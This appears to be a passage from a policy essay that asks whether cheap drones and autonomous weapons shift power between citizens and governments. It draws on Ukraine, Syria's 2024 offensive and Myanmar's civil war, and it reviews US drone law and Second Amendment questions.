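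The Constitution's ban on unreasonable force applies when police use a robot, just as it does when they use a pistol. Courts have also restricted some automated surveillance. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against a Baltimore programme in which planes photographed most of the city during the day so that police could trace people's movements afterwards.

International rules are further off. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If the new text is limited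 to the law of armed conflict, as the expert group's September draft was, it will not restrict police use of these weapons.

### Who could still refuse

Surveillance depends least on anyone's continuing consent. Cameras keep recording when an analyst objects, and a government can replace the analyst. But the government still needs officers to question and arrest the people the software flags.

A person usually has to approve the choice of target, and can refuse. As software lets 20 people do the work of 2,000, far fewer people are in a position to refuse a ruler, and those 20 may have only seconds to think. Attacks at home still need pilots, who can prevent a death by not acting. But there are few of them, so a government can choose them carefully or hire them abroad, as Haiti's has.

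Holding territory still takes the most people. Haiti's government could kill from the air with a few hundred people, but it needed thousands of soldiers and police to retake parts of one city and may not have enough to hold those areas. A ruler facing unrest across a large country would need far more, and a mutiny could still bring him down. A handful of pilots would be enough if he only wanted to kill a few dozen opposition leaders.

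## Whether cheap drones give civilians the means to resist

Civilians can buy drones too, and some writers expect this to restore the balance of power between citizens and the state that tanks and bombers upset. If small drones are becoming the dominant weapon, the people again have the advantage under Orwell's rule about cheap and expensive weapons.

Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism, argues in *Power to the People* that modern technology gives individuals a power to kill that only states used to have. She sees the spread of weapons to ordinary people mainly as a danger. She distinguishes closed technologies such as nuclear weapons, which governments control tightly, from open ones such as dynamite, which spread widely outside governments. An open technology is most likely to reach violent groups if it is cheap, easy to use and carry, and good for more than one purpose. A weapon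 also spreads more easily if it becomes a symbol, as the Kalashnikov did when Mozambique put it on its flag. Small drones meet most of these criteria.

Matthew Petti, writing in Reason in October 2026, argues that the word "drone" now covers two very different weapons. The first generation were expensive aircraft that helped governments watch people. Israel used them against rebels in southern Lebanon in the 1980s and 1990s, and in 2002 the CIA used one to kill a member of al-Qaeda in Yemen. The new generation, which Petti calls "a poor man's air force", comes from consumer products. Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, has surprised the Israeli army with cheap attack drones, and militias on both sides of Yemen's civil war now use similar ones. But these militias are large armed organisations, and several have had years of foreign support, so their use of drones is weaker evidence that drones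 would help unorganised citizens.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that rebels have $1 million to spend on weapons and the government has $1 billion. If the dominant weapon is a $50 million jet, the government can buy 20 and the rebels none. If it is a $500 drone, the government can buy 2 million and the rebels 2,000. The government still has a thousand times as many drones, but the rebels can now do damage they couldn't do before. Cheap drones therefore support the modest version of the armed-citizenry argument, in which citizens need only inflict losses on a government that represses them, more than they support the hope of outright victory.

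### Ukraine's army and its volunteers

People usually cite Ukraine as evidence that cheap drones help the weaker side. Russia invaded in February 2022 with far more soldiers, aircraft and money, and by September 2026 it still had not won. Arnold (2026) writes in *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* that simple, inexpensive drones have become increasingly decisive in Ukraine, where both sides have used millions of them.

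Civilian volunteers raised money for drones, and hobbyists, including a 15-year-old boy named Andrii Pokrasa, helped to find Russian columns near Kyiv in the first weeks of the war. But the information from his drone was useful because Ukraine had artillery that could act on it. In 2024 the defence ministry bought about 1.5 million small attack drones, and Ukraine set up a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed weapons. That branch has at least 40,000 members. Ukraine is a state with taxes, factories and the support of NATO governments. Its success shows that cheap drones can help a smaller army hold off a larger one, which is a different task from overthrowing a government at home.

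### The Syrian offensive of 2024

Syrian rebels overthrew their country's dictator. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group that grew out of al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, led an attack from the north-west on 27 November 2024. According to the EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, the rebels held Aleppo by 1 December, took Hama and Homs within the next week, and declared victory in Damascus on 8 December.

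Drones helped the rebels. Dass (2024), in *Hayat Tahrir al-Sham's Drone Force*, reports that a specialised HTS unit carried out as many as 20 drone strikes a day and that the group also dropped leaflets from drones to encourage defections. Arab Center Washington DC's *Deciphering the Quick Collapse of the Assad Regime* lists the rebels' weapons, including their drones, among four main causes of Assad's fall. McDonald (2024), in *The Drones of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham*, gives more weight to the rebels' professionalism and the regime's weakness. The EUAA's account supports McDonald's view, as it attributes the flight of Assad's soldiers from their positions to war fatigue, corruption, neglect of the army and weakened allies.

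HTS was also very different from a group of armed civilians. It had experimented with drones for about ten years, and Dass argues that its control of territory gave it a safe place to make them and import parts. Just Security reports that HTS began turning itself into a government in 2017 and opened a military academy in 2021.

Foreign help seems to have mattered less. Pabst (2024), in *How Ukraine Is Helping the HTS Militants Who Overthrew Assad*, cites a Washington Post report that Ukraine sent 150 drones and 20 operators in the weeks before the offensive. The analyst Mark Episkopos argues in Responsible Statecraft that this help was militarily unimportant because Assad's army was unready to resist anyway. Drones probably sped up a collapse that depended on soldiers' unwillingness to fight.

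### Myanmar's rebels and the army that copied them

Myanmar is the closest test of whether civilians can use drones to resist, because much of its resistance began among people with almost no weapons. The army overthrew the elected government on 1 February 2021 and killed more than 500 people while crushing the protests that followed. Many protesters then took up arms, alongside ethnic armies that had fought for autonomy for decades.

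Arnold writes that the new groups' biggest problem was a severe shortage of guns and ammunition. A defender of private gun ownership could fairly say that a population with rifles at home would have started from a better position. The rebels turned instead to commercial drones, mostly Chinese. *The war from the sky* (2025), by the conflict monitor ACLED, dates their first reported drone attack to December 2021 and counts more than 2,100 by mid-2025. Arnold thinks the attacks also kept the rebellion alive because fighters shared videos of them online, which raised morale and money.

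The largest gains came after October 2023, when three of the ethnic armies began an offensive in the north-east. Drones partly made up for the aircraft and artillery they lacked. By the end of 2024, according to BBC estimates that Arnold cites, resistance groups held over 40 per cent of the country and the army had stable control of 21 per cent. But the three ethnic armies were well organised and experienced, and they also used captured heavy weapons. The newer groups often lacked the leadership and coordination for large offensives.

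The army then copied its opponents, taking some two and a half years to adopt cheap drones on a large scale. In 2024 it bought 2,000 to 3,000 commercial drones from China, set up a drone directorate and distributed equipment that jams the rebels' drones. That November, at the army's request, China began to block drones and parts from reaching the rebels across its border. ACLED reports that the price of a common type roughly doubled, from $3,000 in 2023 to about $6,250. DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025) reported in July that the rebels might be falling behind.

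Drones were only part of the army's recovery. It had also introduced conscription in February 2024 and received weapons and advice from China and Russia. ACLED recorded 1,134 airstrikes by the army in the first five months of 2025, up from 197 in the same months of 2023. Conventional airstrikes were still its most frequent tactic in 2025, according to The Star's *Junta regains ground with drones, ‘human waves’* (2025), though surveillance drones increasingly guided them. By August 2025 the army had not retaken most of the towns it had lost, and Arnold doubts that drones can replace the troops it would need to hold them. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes 2025 as a drift back towards stalemate.

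The army has gained more ground in 2026. AsiaOne's *Myanmar civil war nears a rare opening for talks* (2026) reported in August that the war had killed more than 100,000 people and that an alliance of resistance groups was open to negotiation. One analyst thought the alliance had given up on overthrowing the army, although the alliance's spokesman said it still wanted the army out of politics. In November the army captured a resistance headquarters and ten other bases in the south, according to state media reports cited in ABC News' *Myanmar army seizes key resistance HQ and bases held by opposition* (2026).

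The rebels have not collapsed. Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region* reports that one of the largest rebel armies is now bringing down the government's drones. Two ethnic groups refused separate peace talks in mid-November, according to DVB's *KNU and KNPP reject separate peace talks* (2026). A week later, DVB's *KIA seizes regime outpost in northern Shan State* (2026) reported that Kachin rebels had cut an army supply route from Mandalay.

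### Walter's forecast

In *Ukraine Changed How I Think About Civil War*, the political scientist Barbara Walter (2026), who studies civil wars, considers what cheap drones would do if Americans had to fight their own government. Her first answer is that they would favour the citizens, because most of America's technical knowledge is outside the Pentagon, in universities, companies and people's heads. Armies also buy weapons slowly and pass decisions through a chain of command, while citizens could adapt quickly and would be hard to track.

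Walter then argued that governments would learn if the war went on. They have more money, factories, data and computing power than rebels, and they control communications. A government could combine camera footage, phone data and financial records to find rebels hiding among civilians. With increasingly autonomous weapons, it would also need fewer people willing to kill fellow citizens, even if a person still approved each attack.

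The last step of Walter's argument is about morale. Ukrainians keep fighting because defeat would probably cost them their country, whereas people who lost to their own government would still have one. If drones were relentlessly killing members of the resistance, Walter suspects that many would decide a dictatorship was better than death. She concludes that drones could make countries harder to conquer and governments harder to overthrow from within.

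| War | Who supplied the weaker side's drones | Territory it held | How fast its opponent caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, since 2022 | Its own industry, with foreign money and parts | Most of the country | Within about two years, without winning |
| Syria, 2024 | Mostly HTS itself | Part of the north-west, for years beforehand | It did not |
| Myanmar, since 2021 | Commercial sellers, mostly Chinese, until China restricted supplies | Ethnic border areas at first, later over 40 per cent of the country | About two and a half years |

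Myanmar fits most of Walter's sequence. The rebels gained first, and the army then adapted with help from foreign factories. Her prediction about morale has been less accurate. The resistance has lasted almost six years, and many of its members belong to the same Bamar majority that dominates the army. Ethnic minorities may see the army much as Ukrainians see Russia's, which would help explain their persistence. However, Myanmar's army cannot find and kill its opponents nearly as reliably as the government Walter imagines, even though it has Chinese facial-recognition cameras in some cities. The recent interest in talks might also be an early sign of the exhaustion she expects.

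Syria fits less well, since Assad had years to respond to the rebels' drones and failed. But his economy and alliances had decayed, so he had lost the advantages in money and industry that a government usually has over rebels. A rich government with a loyal army would be a much harder opponent.

In all three wars, the fighters who gained most from drones had territory where their enemy could not easily arrest them and suppliers who kept replacing what they lost. American citizens rising against their own government would start with neither. They would have more engineers than Myanmar's rebels did, but police could find an engineer in an American suburb much more easily than one in the hills of Shan State.

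Walter's sequence assumes that the war starts before the government has adapted. Glau Hansen, a commenter on her article, objects that the government is already building this capacity without anyone fighting back. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is evidence for that. In the deterrence model from the first section, a ruler holds back if his chance of failure is above 0.3. Suppose private drones would raise that chance to 0.4 today, but only to 0.2 once the government has good defences. A usurper would then expect to lose 30 by acting today and to gain 30 by waiting for the defences. A patient usurper would therefore wait until the citizens had lost their early advantage.

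### American rules on private drones

American law makes it hard for citizens to prepare armed drones in advance. Since 2018 federal law has prohibited flying a drone armed with a dangerous weapon without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration, with a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. Older laws require federal approval before a private person can make or own a bomb or grenade. Some states, including Wisconsin and Oregon, also ban armed drones. According to Popular Science's *Fear Not The Drone Apocalypse*, Connecticut moved to outlaw them after a teenager attached a gun and later a flamethrower to drones.

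Unarmed drones are legal, but federal law requires owners to register most that weigh more than 250 grams. Registered drones must also broadcast an identifying number, their location and usually the pilot's location. Federal law forbids a comparable national register of guns.

Imports are a further constraint, because Chinese companies make most of the consumer drones Americans fly. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, citing national security, stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones, with some later exceptions. Unapproved models can't be sold in the United States, but people could still buy and fly models approved earlier. If the policy creates a larger American industry, citizens may eventually depend less on China, but they will depend more on companies that their own government can control.

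The law on disabling drones also favours the government. Federal law counts drones as aircraft and makes damaging an aircraft a crime, so a civilian who shot down a police drone would risk federal prosecution. Federal law also bans private jamming equipment. For years only a few federal departments could lawfully bring down a drone, but in December 2025 Congress allowed state and local police with federal training to do so in some circumstances.

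A $25,000 penalty would hardly deter people who had already decided to rebel, but the laws against armed drones make it harder to prepare beforehand. Gun owners can collect weapons and practise with them openly for decades, which nobody can lawfully do with armed drones.

### Whether the Second Amendment could cover drones

The Supreme Court has not decided whether the Constitution could protect an armed drone. The argument for protection starts from *Heller*, which held that the right to arms extends to modern weapons as well as those of 1791. *Everything Is Not Terminator* (Weaver, 2022) notes that military technology often becomes consumer technology, and describes hypothetical home security systems and personal guard drones that use AI to identify threats before using force. An owner could argue that such a machine serves the same purpose as a pistol.

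Small drones might also be protected as militia weapons. In *United States v. Miller* (1939), the Supreme Court asked whether a sawn-off shotgun had any reasonable relationship to an efficient militia. Few weapons would now be more useful to a militia than small drones, so a court that used this as its main test would have trouble excluding them.

Courts today are more likely to begin with *Heller*, which poses two problems for drones. The ruling protects weapons that a person can carry, and owners do not carry drones while flying them. It also favours weapons in common use. Americans have registered hundreds of thousands of drones, but very few armed ones, partly because federal law forbids flying them. As in the AR-15 cases, a test based on popularity helps a government that bans a weapon before it becomes common. The courts have not decided whether drones are protected arms, although Popular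 Science treats it as settled that they are not.

A further objection to autonomous weapons is that their owner might be absent when they fired. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), Iowa's supreme court upheld damages against a couple who had rigged a shotgun in their empty farmhouse to fire at anyone who opened a bedroom door. It had badly wounded a trespasser looking for old bottles. The court reasoned that owners may not use a device to inflict harm they could not lawfully inflict in person. A weapon with good AI might identify threats far better than a trap does, and perhaps better than a frightened homeowner, but a court would still have to trust the weapon's assessment before calling the shooting self-defence.

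### Who else would have the drones

Terrorists and gangs can also afford any weapon cheap enough for citizens to use against a tyrant. The Brooklyn Rail's *From Car Bomb to Drone* (2026) describes small drones as easy to get almost everywhere and says most accounts trace their use in terrorism to the Islamic State. Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots* notes that powerful states were the main users of combat drones until recently. Drug cartels in Mexico and guerrillas in Colombia now use them too.

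An attack in Iraq shows the danger drones pose to elected governments. In October 2021, parties linked to Iranian-backed militias lost many seats in a parliamentary election and called the result fraudulent. The next month, explosive drones struck the Baghdad home of the prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, who survived. The militias were suspected but denied involvement. Overthrowing Wilmington's government in 1898 took perhaps 2,000 armed men who were willing to show their faces. Drones could let a much smaller group threaten officials from a distance, without revealing who its members are or how little support they have.

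Rebels who use drones successfully may govern badly. In March 2025, three months after HTS took power, forces on the new government's side massacred members of Syria's Alawite minority. United Nations investigators estimated that about 1,400 people died in that month's violence. Assad's government had killed far more people, so Syrians could still reasonably be glad he was gone. But HTS won because it was well organised and its enemy was weak, and neither is evidence that a group will respect other people's rights.

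Cronin wants democracies to regulate open technologies more firmly, without becoming repressive. In *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a discussion of Cronin's book, the political scientist Deborah Avant objects that this relies too much on states to keep order and neglects the harm they can do with the same technology. Cronin replies that her book criticises autocratic abuse but is mainly about non-state groups. In Myanmar, both the state and non-state groups pose a danger. By May 2025, ACLED had attributed at least 191 deaths, including those of at least 158 civilians, to the army's drone strikes.

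Avant also warns that the features that attract violent groups to a technology, such as low cost and ease of use, also make it useful to everyone else. Many of the drones in Myanmar's war were originally crop sprayers. A ban strict enough to keep drones from every armed group would also take them from farmers, while the army would keep its own.
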